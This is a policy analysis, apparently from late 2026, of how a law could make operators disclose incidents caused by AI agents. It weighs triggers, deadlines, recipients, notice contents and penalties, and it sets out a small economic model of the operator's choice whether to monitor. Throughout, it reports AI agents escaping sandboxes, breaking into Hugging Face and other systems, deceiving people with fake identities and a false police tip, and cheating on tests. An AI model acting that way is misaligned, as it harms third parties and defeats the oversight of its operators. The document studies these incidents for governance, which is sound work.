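The penalties are harder to copy. Cruise and Texas A&M needed permission to continue their work, so a regulator could stop them quickly. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require a permit to test a model, and a fine of $1 million would matter little to OpenAI or Anthropic. Ortega proposes letting a government agency require all relevant AI providers to improve their safeguards after an incident at one of them.

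Neither system offers much guidance on telling the affected party. The woman in San Francisco knew that a car had hit her, and laboratory workers are usually present at the accident that exposes them. But most of the organisations that AI agents are known to have entered in 2026 did not notice until someone told them.

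## What would a disclosure duty for AI agents have to specify?

A law that requires operators to disclose incidents has to specify which events count, who reports them, to whom and how soon. US agencies, a member of Congress, an AI developer and policy researchers made proposals on these points in 2026, but none appears to have become an enforceable duty by early December.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

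The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded reporting after Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the false police tip. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the news on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance. Practices 8, 9 and 10 of that guidance cover notifying affected parties, notifying government and informing the public.

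The researchers' recommendations came from Arnold and Llerena in July and from GovAI in September, in a policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who reports | Recipients | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices 8 to 10 | Compromised or exploited systems, for affected parties; control incidents and near misses, for government | Organisations training or evaluating agents | Affected parties, NIST and NSA; the public where appropriate | As early as feasible for the public |
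| White House demand | Security incidents involving a company's models | AI companies | Government, affected parties and the public | Immediately |
| Moran's bill | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects | Commerce, which passes the most serious to congressional leaders | 7 days from discovery; Commerce then has 48 hours |
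| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents; an "imminent enumerated risk" for evaluators | The largest developers; registered outside evaluators | Commerce | 72 hours for evaluators |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use | Frontier developers | Government; lessons also go to other developers | Early, encouraged by trial safe harbours |
| Arnold and Llerena | Events likely to change what government or the public knows about the risks | Frontier developers | State and federal bodies able to act | A simple notice, then a fuller report |

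### What should trigger a report?

Requiring proven harm would keep the number of reports small enough for an agency to read them all, which is the best argument for it. But harm may become clear only after a long investigation. Anthropic's July account, for example, did not mention the company records that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted. If notice had depended on proven harm, the affected company might have waited weeks for the warning it needed to find the damage. Arnold and Llerena also point out that when an event is as destructive as the state laws require, the government and the public will already know about it.

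Unauthorised access is an easier trigger to recognise early, because the operator only has to find that its agent used somebody's account or server without permission. Security teams make that judgment every day. However, this trigger would not cover agents that deceive people or send false information through a public form.

A trigger based on control incidents also covers deception and false information. But the operator must decide whether the agent's actions were significant and whether anyone had instructed the agent to take them. The second question could take weeks to answer, because an attacker's hidden instructions might be in any of the hundreds of web pages the agent read.

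GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include near misses, which reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, also supports collecting them, because a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a customer may all use parts of the same system, and a failure that one discovers may matter to the others.

The table below applies the four triggers to five events from 2026. "Proven harm" means any established loss to an outsider, including the cost of repairs. This threshold is far lower than the deaths, injuries or billion-dollar damage in the state laws.

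| Event | Proven harm | Unauthorised access | Any control incident | Near misses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare portal | Not established | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent in a British government test uses fake identities to push malicious code | No | Probably not, because the maintainer refused the code | Yes | Yes |
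| Claude sends a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police | No | No, because the form was public | Yes, if a false tip is "significant" | Yes |
| Claude models exploit faults in Anthropic's own sandboxes without reaching anyone outside | No | No outside system | Only if the actions were "significant" | Yes |

Even this generous version of the harm trigger clearly covers only one of the five cases, and an access trigger covers two. Access is not enough as a trigger because the British and Philadelphia cases both involved deceiving real people or giving them false information.

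The objection to the wider triggers is over-reporting. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares the problem to a company's definition of a cyberattack. If the definition is too narrow, the company misses attacks, and if it is too wide, its security team wastes time. A complicated definition gives attackers time to do more damage while staff work out whether the event counts.

The number of outside incidents does not look overwhelming. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar says that about half of the known cases reached an outside party. If that share applies to his tally of more than 80 cases, operators would have had to notify people about roughly 40 of them. Near misses could be far more numerous. Nobody has published a count, but a single faulty setting could affect thousands of runs.

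Arnold and Llerena would manage the volume of reports by requiring only a light report for a wide range of events and more demanding disclosures for the narrow categories in today's laws. Either loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too.

Arnold and Llerena's main test is whether an event would change what government or the public understands about the risks. It works less well in a statute, because a developer would have to guess what officials already know. It is more useful as advice to an agency writing a list of reportable events. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to write this list, so that it can drop events that have become well understood.

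A law could also use a different trigger for each recipient. An affected organisation needs to hear about any unauthorised access to its systems and any attempt to deceive its staff. This should apply even if an attacker prompted the agent, since the repairs are the same. Government needs to hear about significant control incidents, whether or not they reached anybody outside. Near misses could go into a regular summary, perhaps alongside the reports on internal risks that California already collects every three months. The summary could count a faulty setting once, however many runs it affected.

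### Who should have to report?

The developer can usually explain an agent's behaviour best, because it has the model and knows how the model was trained. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House task force, holds developers responsible when their AI products hack websites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

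But the organisation running the agent has the records of the run and may be the first to see that something is wrong. In the British case, this operator was a government institute that had trained neither of the models involved. A duty on the operator would cover a developer testing its own model, an outside evaluator and a business using an agent. The operator would notify the affected party and the developer, and the developer would then explain the model's behaviour to the government.

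The law should name one organisation to send the first notice. Anthropic and Irregular each thought the other had sent one, and a similar misunderstanding could leave a victim uninformed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. Such terms would help the companies that sign the contract, but they can't replace a legal duty because they would normally give no rights to a third party whose server the agent enters.

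Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators their own duty to report. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk". That phrase suggests a future danger from a set list, so the duty might not apply to an evaluator whose test had already led to a break-in at a small company.

Technology companies took a different view in 2021, when Congress was considering general cyber reporting rules. Miller (2021) testified to a House committee that the duty should fall on the affected organisation instead of its suppliers. This avoids several reports of one event, and it works when the organisation is the first to notice the fault in its own network. But after an intrusion by an AI agent, often only the agent's operator knows it happened.

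Sometimes nobody knows which operator is responsible, as with some of the activity that Transluce found on US government websites. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable agent attribution, which means better ways to connect an agent's actions with whoever runs it. For example, an operator could register the network addresses its agents use, or have its gateway add an identifying label to every request. The gateway should add the label rather than the agent, because an agent trying to hide could leave it out. Even then, requests from an agent that escaped through another organisation's server would appear to come from that server.

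The burden on small firms is a reason to limit who must report. Anthropic based its draft on its June 2026 framework, which would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department choose which models to cover, after consulting developers and other experts to avoid unnecessary burdens.

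A disclosure duty could reasonably exempt small evaluators from writing a long technical report or paying for an independent investigation. It should still require them to tell the affected company about a break-in, because that company faces the same repairs whoever ran the agent. Telling the company may take only an email and a phone call. Most of the work is finding out what the agent did, which any responsible operator would have to do anyway.

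### Who should hear first?

Under practice 8, the agencies advise operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In the Hugging Face attack, this would include the customer of the cloud company Modal whose application the agents used to launch part of it. Under practice 9, which covers reports to government, operators should first meet any legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and NSA.

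The affected organisation should be notified first because it can close the weakness and save its logs. A government agency should be notified at the same time if the agent is still active or has attacked several organisations, since one victim cannot warn the others. As PYMNTS and Baker Botts describe them, both proposed federal bills provide for reports to the Commerce Department but not for notice to affected organisations. A developer could therefore meet its reporting deadline without telling the company whose records its agent had altered.

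The White House has made a broader demand that companies tell the affected institutions about every incident and cooperate with them, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Clayton also asked Anthropic to be immediately and fully transparent with everyone concerned, including the public.

Immediate publication could expose unrepaired flaws. To avoid this, security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a repair. The agencies already advise operators to patch or report any vulnerability an agent exploited. A disclosure duty should therefore name the maker of the flawed software as a separate recipient. OpenAI, for example, told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's package store.

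A disclosure law can require early notice without early publication of the flaw. The first public statement might give the date, the type of incident and the model, but leave out how the agent got in. The law should also limit how long the rest stays secret, or an operator could use an unfinished repair as an excuse for never publishing. The Vanguard USA describes practice 10 as advice to share details with the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, which leaves the operator to set that limit.

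A notice also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how CISA itself failed at this. A researcher found keys to some of CISA's cloud accounts in a public repository, but nine emails about them went unanswered. CISA learned of the problem in May 2026, when an investigative reporter asked about the keys. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish contact details in a standard file called security.txt, keep security reports separate from customer support, and acknowledge reports, ideally within two or three business days.

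Those practices would also suit organisations that might receive a notice about an AI agent. Three days after Anthropic began sending its notices in July, it had yet to reach one of the affected organisations. If nobody acknowledged an operator's email within three business days, a law could require the operator to ask CISA or a national response team to deliver the warning.

Reports are of little use if they stay with an agency that cannot act on them. Arnold and Llerena want state agencies to share them with governors, legislatures and federal officials, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal use. The EU could also share information with the United States, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act permits exchanges with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

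### When should the clock start?

The proposed deadlines range from "immediately" to seven days, but the date they run from can matter more than their length. In Philadelphia, Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard on 7 October. If a law had required notice to the police within 72 hours of detection, the deadline would have been 1 October, six days before the actual notice. If the 72 hours had run from when Claude sent the tip, the deadline would have been 21 July, before Anthropic knew the tip existed.

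If the reporting deadline runs from the event itself, operators have a strong reason to watch their agents closely. But they also break the law whenever their monitoring misses an incident, however carefully they built it. Most reporting rules therefore set the deadline from detection, sometimes with the words "knew or should have known" to cover companies that ignore obvious signs.

An operator may detect a problem before it can link its agents to an affected organisation. OpenAI saw an alert on 19 July but did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until 20 July, so it could hardly have told Hugging Face earlier that it was responsible. But if every deadline waited for that link, an operator could leave the government uninformed while it investigated an agent that was plainly outside its limits.

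The duty to tell an affected party could start when the operator has good reason to believe that its agent has reached that party's systems, while the duty to tell the government could start when the operator detects the control incident. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had started a 72-hour deadline, the company would have had to report by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It would have had to explain to the government why it was letting the run continue, though this would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

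Evidence from outsiders can also start the time limit for disclosure. If a research group sends an operator credible evidence that its agent has broken into a website, the operator should not be able to delay the start of that limit by leaving the message unread.

Industry's main argument against short deadlines is that early reports are unreliable and distract the people who are stopping the attack. Miller asked for at least 72 hours and for the duty to cover only verified incidents. Arnold and Llerena partly agree: they think only the most severe events need a rapid response from the authorities, and many others, including events like the Hugging Face breach, could be reported on a more relaxed schedule. For information about unreleased models, they favour regular reports, which METR has said save time and avoid rushed assessments just before a release.

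That schedule may suit a government agency trying to understand a model, but it does not suit an affected company whose logs may disappear after 90 days. Operators can meet a short deadline without being certain, provided the law lets them correct or withdraw a notice, as American nuclear plants can. If only verified incidents had to be reported, operators that investigated slowly would have longer to report than those that investigated quickly.

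A disclosure deadline that starts at detection does not make operators detect incidents sooner. A law would have to require monitoring, or set a time limit for reviewing the records of agents that had internet access, to do that. None of the six proposals is known to set such a time limit.

### What should the notice contain?

American defence contractors already file a short early report of this kind. *Report a Cyber Incident*, a page from the US military's cyber crime centre (DC3), lists 14 items. Contractors must report whatever information they can obtain on these within 72 hours of discovering an incident. Several items identify the company and its contract. The rest include the date of discovery, the locations involved, the type of compromise, the attacker's method and the result.

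A first notice to an organisation that an AI agent has entered could be shorter:

- when the agent was active, and from which network addresses
- which systems, accounts and credentials it used
- what it read, copied, changed or left behind, as far as anyone knows
- whether it is still active
- a person to contact at any hour

The list of credentials matters because the operator may be unable to cancel them. TechRadar points out that the agencies tell operators to revoke only the credentials they control, so the affected organisation has to cancel the rest. It also has to look for anything the agent left behind, such as new accounts or messages for other agents.

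The first notice should leave out theories about why the agent acted. Anthropic's own later investigation overturned its July explanation of what its models believed. An affected company can repair its server without knowing whether the model thought the server was real.

The explanation of why the agent acted as it did belongs in a fuller report to the government. In practice 9, the agencies ask that voluntary reports concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them, not only on which systems the agent compromised. Under practice 8, operators also share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders. If an agent attacked several companies, its transcript may contain data from all of them, so the operator would have to remove the other victims' information before sending it.

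Arnold and Llerena list questions that a full report on the Hugging Face breach should have answered. Some, taken from Stephen Casper, concern how worrying the behaviour was: how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts put the agents under strong pressure, and how far the models' safeguards differed from those of public models. Others concern the company's conduct, such as whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it told those affected. Arnold and Llerena also ask when the company will restart the models and with what protections.

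Answering these questions would take much more information than the date and short description that the state laws require. OpenAI eventually answered many of them voluntarily. But Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, a company that gives full answers attracts more scrutiny than one that says little.

Common fields would make reports easier to compare. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, how the operator contained it, the evidence and the effects. Participants in NIST's workshop also recommended common formats. Beyond the report itself, GovAI would require developers to preserve specified data, so that investigators could check their account, and to make a plan to fix the failure, which somebody would later verify.

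### Secrecy, investigation and penalties

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep their training methods secret, and affected companies may not want customers to know that an agent entered their systems. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on confidentiality, and would let companies combine reports and remove names in some cases. They also value public discussion, because outside experts identified many of the important questions about Hugging Face within days.

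A law could keep training details, unrepaired flaws and victims' names confidential and still make public the operator's name, the model and a description of what happened. Operators would get less anonymity than NASA gives pilots, but customers who rely on a model have a reason to know which one failed.

GovAI wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, because a developer that investigates itself chooses what to look for. METR's brief inquiry at OpenAI gave the public evidence it would otherwise lack, but METR needed the company's permission. Ortega would instead give a government agency legal authority to obtain the information it needed to find an incident's cause. The agency could also coordinate emergency containment.

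MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the White House task force, has discussed an arrangement in which independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check and enforce compliance. This would cost the government less than sending its own investigators to every incident. But a board might pass on only part of a damaging report, so the auditor should have to send serious findings directly to the agency.

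Investigators would need access to models and records that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. That is a reason to vet investigators, let them work on the developer's premises, as METR did, and investigate only a few cases this way. The agency would choose those cases after reading the first reports.

The White House demand has no stated penalty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force has not said how it will monitor compliance. A company that depends on government contracts may still take the demand seriously, while a smaller evaluator without them has less to lose by ignoring it.

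Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model, but only in extreme cases. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage or deaths on that scale. This emergency power would do little to make a company send an overdue notice.

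A late-notice penalty that grows each day would work better than a single capped fine, because the operator would always save money by reporting sooner. The US order on self-driving car crashes has such a daily penalty. The law could reserve its heaviest penalties for operators that hide an incident or submit a false account.

### Unreleased and open-weight models

Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, often with fewer safeguards. They and GovAI both want reporting to cover models in internal use. A law that covered models only after their release would have missed most of the known 2026 incidents.

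Developers can object that strange behaviour is normal in early training and that every report reveals something about an unannounced product. The first objection supports setting a significance threshold. An agent that fails to follow instructions in a sealed sandbox need not be reportable, but one that enters another organisation's server should be, whatever stage its model has reached. Keeping reports confidential would address most of the second objection, since a victim does not need to know how the developer trained the model.

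If a disclosure duty depends on what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements to prevent this.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer has no transcript and no way to stop the agent. For these models, a duty on the developer alone would achieve little. The operator could still notify an affected party, and the operator's duty to do so should not depend on the model's size or on whether the Commerce Department has listed it.

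Enforcement would be weak against individuals, who may not know the law or may be running the agent to commit a crime. The developer could still help by accepting reports from victims and checking whether other users had seen the same behaviour. If the fault lay in the model's training, only the developer could warn everybody who had downloaded the model, though it could not make them install a corrected version.

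### One federal rule or several state rules?

A developer with an incident to report could soon face a 15-day deadline in California and 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, as well as European and sector-specific rules. Staff would have to fill in several forms with different definitions while trying to stop an agent. Anthropic's draft would reduce this overlap by overriding some state laws on incident reporting, risk disclosure and outside evaluation.

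A federal law could replace the state rules with weaker ones. Anthropic's draft covers only the largest developers, while the state laws require all frontier developers to report. A common form, accepted by every agency, would remove much of the extra work without lowering any standard. Congress could also limit the override to states' reporting rules and delay it until the federal duty was in force. The three state laws already allow federal reporting rules that meet certain conditions to take the place of their own.

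The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Moran's bill will probably not become law by then, in which case a member will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's draft still needs a member to introduce it. According to The Vanguard USA, a narrower Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it would not cover developers and evaluators that do not supply the military.

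The White House task force may shape what the new Congress does. Clayton says it is considering compulsory reporting, and that one of its main priorities is a timely process for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate their response. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, between 1 and 13 February 2027, depending on whether the period began when Trump created the task force or when it started work. Federal reporting has better prospects than most AI regulation because a Republican sponsor, a leading developer and the president's task force have all shown interest in some form of it. Trump's opposition to broader AI rules makes a short reporting law more likely than one with independent investigations and strict testing standards.

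A law may not settle the details quickly. Moran's bill would leave the Commerce Department to decide which models it covers and develop the reporting thresholds. Congress left similar decisions to CISA when it passed the critical infrastructure reporting law, CIRCIA, in March 2022, and the final rule was still under review in November 2026. To avoid a similar wait, Congress could write a simple rule into the statute, such as a duty to notify any organisation whose systems an agent has entered without permission, and let the department refine the other triggers later.

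## Would a duty to report discourage companies from looking?

A duty to notify applies only once an operator knows what its agent has done, so a disclosure law could give operators a reason not to read their agents' transcripts. A candid report can also be used against the operator. Hoefer notes that a record of what failed, and when the company found out, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

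A lawsuit against OpenAI gives this objection some force. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026, claiming that unsafe testing had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. One of his main figures came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta contrasts that number with the 27 cases OpenAI had made public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that he appeared to be singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

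The lawsuit is weaker evidence against a reporting law than it may seem. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company may have supplied the larger figure because it had to. If OpenAI had published all the cases, Bonta could not have complained about the gap. Still, other developers may conclude that a company with fewer known incidents would have been less likely to be sued.

Detailed records could also increase the penalty. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered from the attack counted as one, each would owe $44 million. No court has decided how to count violations in this case, or whether there were any.

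### Two theories of self-reporting

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the economic case for rewarding confession in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the government catches a rule-breaking company with probability *p* and fines it *f*. A company that stays silent expects to pay *pf*, so it will come forward if the fine for companies that confess is slightly less than that. With a 30% chance of detection and a fine of $1 million, the reduced fine would be just under $300,000. Breaking the rule remains almost as expensive as before, but the government no longer has to investigate companies that have confessed.

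Kaplow and Shavell assume that rule-breakers know what they have done. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) considers companies that have to find out whether their employees have broken the law. A company that is liable for its employees' crimes has a reason to watch them, because employees who fear detection commit fewer crimes. But watching also produces evidence, which makes the government more likely to punish the company. If the second effect is stronger, a higher fine can lead the company to watch less.

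Arlen's argument applies most clearly to searches of old transcripts. Such a search cannot undo a break-in, but it can expose the operator to penalties. Live monitoring can stop an agent before it reaches anyone, which leaves the operator with less to report. A badly designed reporting law is therefore more likely to discourage reviews like the one that uncovered the false police tip in Philadelphia than to discourage automatic shutdowns.

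### A small model of the operator's choice

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent has already entered another company's server. Reporting the incident would cost the operator 10 in penalties, legal fees and lost business. If the operator doesn't report it, there is a 0.3 probability that outsiders will discover it, which would cost the operator 20. The expected cost of silence is 0.3 × 20 = 6, less than the 10 it would cost to report, so the operator stays silent.

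Legislators might respond by raising the cost of proven concealment to 50. An operator that has looked and found the incident now expects silence to cost 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it reports the incident. But an operator that has not looked has concealed nothing, so its expected cost is still 6. Punishing concealment therefore gets operators to report the incidents they know about, but gives them no reason to look for others.

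Now suppose the law also cuts the cost of reporting to 4, and monitoring costs 1. Monitoring and reporting then cost 5 in total, which is less than 6, so the operator monitors.

The other remedy is to require monitoring and log-keeping. Suppose reporting still costs 10, but an operator that outsiders catch without the required monitoring pays an extra 20. Not looking then costs 0.3 × 40 = 12, while looking and reporting costs 10 + 1 = 11. The table includes the monitoring cost of 1 in both options that involve looking.

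| Rules | Look and report | Look and stay silent | Don't look | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 11 | 7 | 6 | Don't look |
| Concealment costs 50 | 11 | 16 | 6 | Don't look |
| Concealment costs 50; reporting costs 4 | 5 | 16 | 6 | Look and report |
| Concealment costs 50; failing to monitor costs an extra 20 | 11 | 16 | 12 | Look and report |

Compulsory monitoring gives the operator a stronger reason to prevent incidents by building a better sandbox, because it raises the cost of an incident from the original 6 to 11. Making reporting cheap lowers that cost slightly, to 5.

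In practice, an operator has to decide whether to monitor before it knows whether an incident has happened. If only one series of tests in ten leads to an incident, cheaper reporting saves the operator an average of 0.1 × (6 − 4) = 0.2, which is less than the 1 it would spend on monitoring. The extra penalty of 20 does not make monitoring worthwhile either, because it applies only after outsiders discover an incident. Not looking would cost an average of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, compared with 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 for looking and reporting. Inspectors would therefore need to check for monitoring and logs before anything goes wrong.

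The model leaves out the operator's own reasons to look. Agents that cheat make test results worthless, and OpenAI's agents also took over part of its internal network. Anthropic reviewed its old transcripts though no law is known to have required it. But it began only after the Hugging Face attack had become public, so its review is little evidence of what companies do without public attention.

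A duty to keep records would at least let investigators examine them later, though the records would not help an affected organisation until somebody read them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve model weights and telemetry (data that a system automatically records about its own operation), according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

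### Whose intention counts?

How much an operator risks by reporting depends heavily on what it would be admitting to. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. But courts have not treated AI agents as capable of criminal intent, which employees can have.

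The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally covers people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says he would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current law (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Prosecutors would have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

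Others think the law might cover an operator that took obvious risks. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to a CFAA provision on reckless damage, which might apply to a company that disabled safeguards while leaving a network connection open. That provision still requires the original access to be intentional, so it raises the same dispute about whose intention counts. Private claims under the CFAA largely face the same problem, and they also require at least $5,000 in losses, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court that recently considered the issue takes the position that an agent can't violate hacking law but its user might.

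Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI under the state's hacking law on 29 September. LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) adds that LASST was not itself a victim, as far as it knows, and sued after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

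Laws that base liability on what operators knew give them a reason to avoid finding out, but ignorance should become a weaker defence as more incidents become public. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed. He also warns that later defendants will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an event. One company's disclosure can therefore make it harder for its competitors to plead ignorance.

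### Liability bills without a reward for reporting

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

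Under the words "reason to know", a developer could not escape liability by skipping an obvious test. A court could also treat monitoring as one of the reasonable safeguards. But a test showing that a model can hack would help prove that the developer knew, and MeriTalk's account mentions no lower penalty for companies that report. Murphy says that the heads of big AI companies could face prison, so executives might want lawyers to control every internal investigation. That would probably slow the first warning to a victim.

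Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. He argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that a plaintiff would struggle to prove carelessness, because nobody has settled what reasonable care requires and the developer holds the evidence. Ohm also favours strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, takes a related approach. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

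Strict liability would help victims who can identify the operator, but it could make Arlen's problem worse. Suppose that, in the model's starting position, the agent caused 30 in damage and the operator must compensate the victim whenever the incident comes to light. Reporting would cost 10 + 30 = 40, while not looking would cost 0.3 × (20 + 30) = 15. The operator would save 25 by not looking, even before counting the cost of monitoring. Without strict liability, it would save only 4. A strict liability law therefore needs to be combined with either a much heavier penalty for unreported incidents or compulsory monitoring.

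Congress may soon have to consider liability and reporting together. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a business leaders' group that wants both compulsory incident reports and AI liability rules. But at the Senate hearing, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee put more emphasis on competing with China.

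### Keeping reports out of court

A law could stop plaintiffs from using a report as evidence but still let them obtain the logs behind it. Congress included such a protection in CIRCIA, the reporting law for critical infrastructure. Courts may not admit a required report, or a document created solely to prepare it, but the protection does not cover the company's other records. This seems a sensible model for AI incidents, because the operator could explain its mistakes frankly to a government agency without giving plaintiffs a summary of the case against it.

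Preventing reports from being used as evidence against the companies that make them might have little effect. Many American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that doctors will speak openly and patients will sue less. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits against surgeons and increased them against other doctors. An apology may alert a patient to a mistake, and the patient's lawyer can then look for other evidence. A notice about an AI agent could have the same effect, since many organisations would not otherwise know they had anything to sue over.

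Moran's bill offers a simpler way to make a first report less burdensome. Companies could file in good faith what they knew and complete the report later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A company would then have less reason to wait until it was certain.

### Reduced penalties

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties for self-reporting since the 1990s. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions avoids the part of the penalty based on seriousness. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that meets every condition except systematic checking gets a 75% reduction. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious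 actual harm.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies reported under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. A similar offer to AI companies might produce many reports about faulty settings and few about break-ins. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Lower penalties for self-reporting therefore seem to work better when companies also face a real chance of getting caught.

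Cartels provide stronger evidence for leniency. In 1993 the US Justice Department began automatically sparing from prosecution the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation started. Nathan Miller (2009) estimated that the detection rate for cartels then rose by 62% and the formation rate fell by 59%. He inferred both figures from the pattern of discoveries, because nobody can count secret cartels directly.

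The cartel policy works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer testing its own model usually doesn't have to worry about someone else reporting first. But if an outside evaluator is involved, both may hold records of the same run. If only the first to report received a reduced penalty, neither could safely leave the reporting to the other.

Another bill offers protection in return for a different kind of disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 proposal would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published how their systems work, unless they had acted recklessly, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. The bill deals mainly with mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI. A developer could publish this information before an incident happened, and the bill would then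 give it no further reason to report one.

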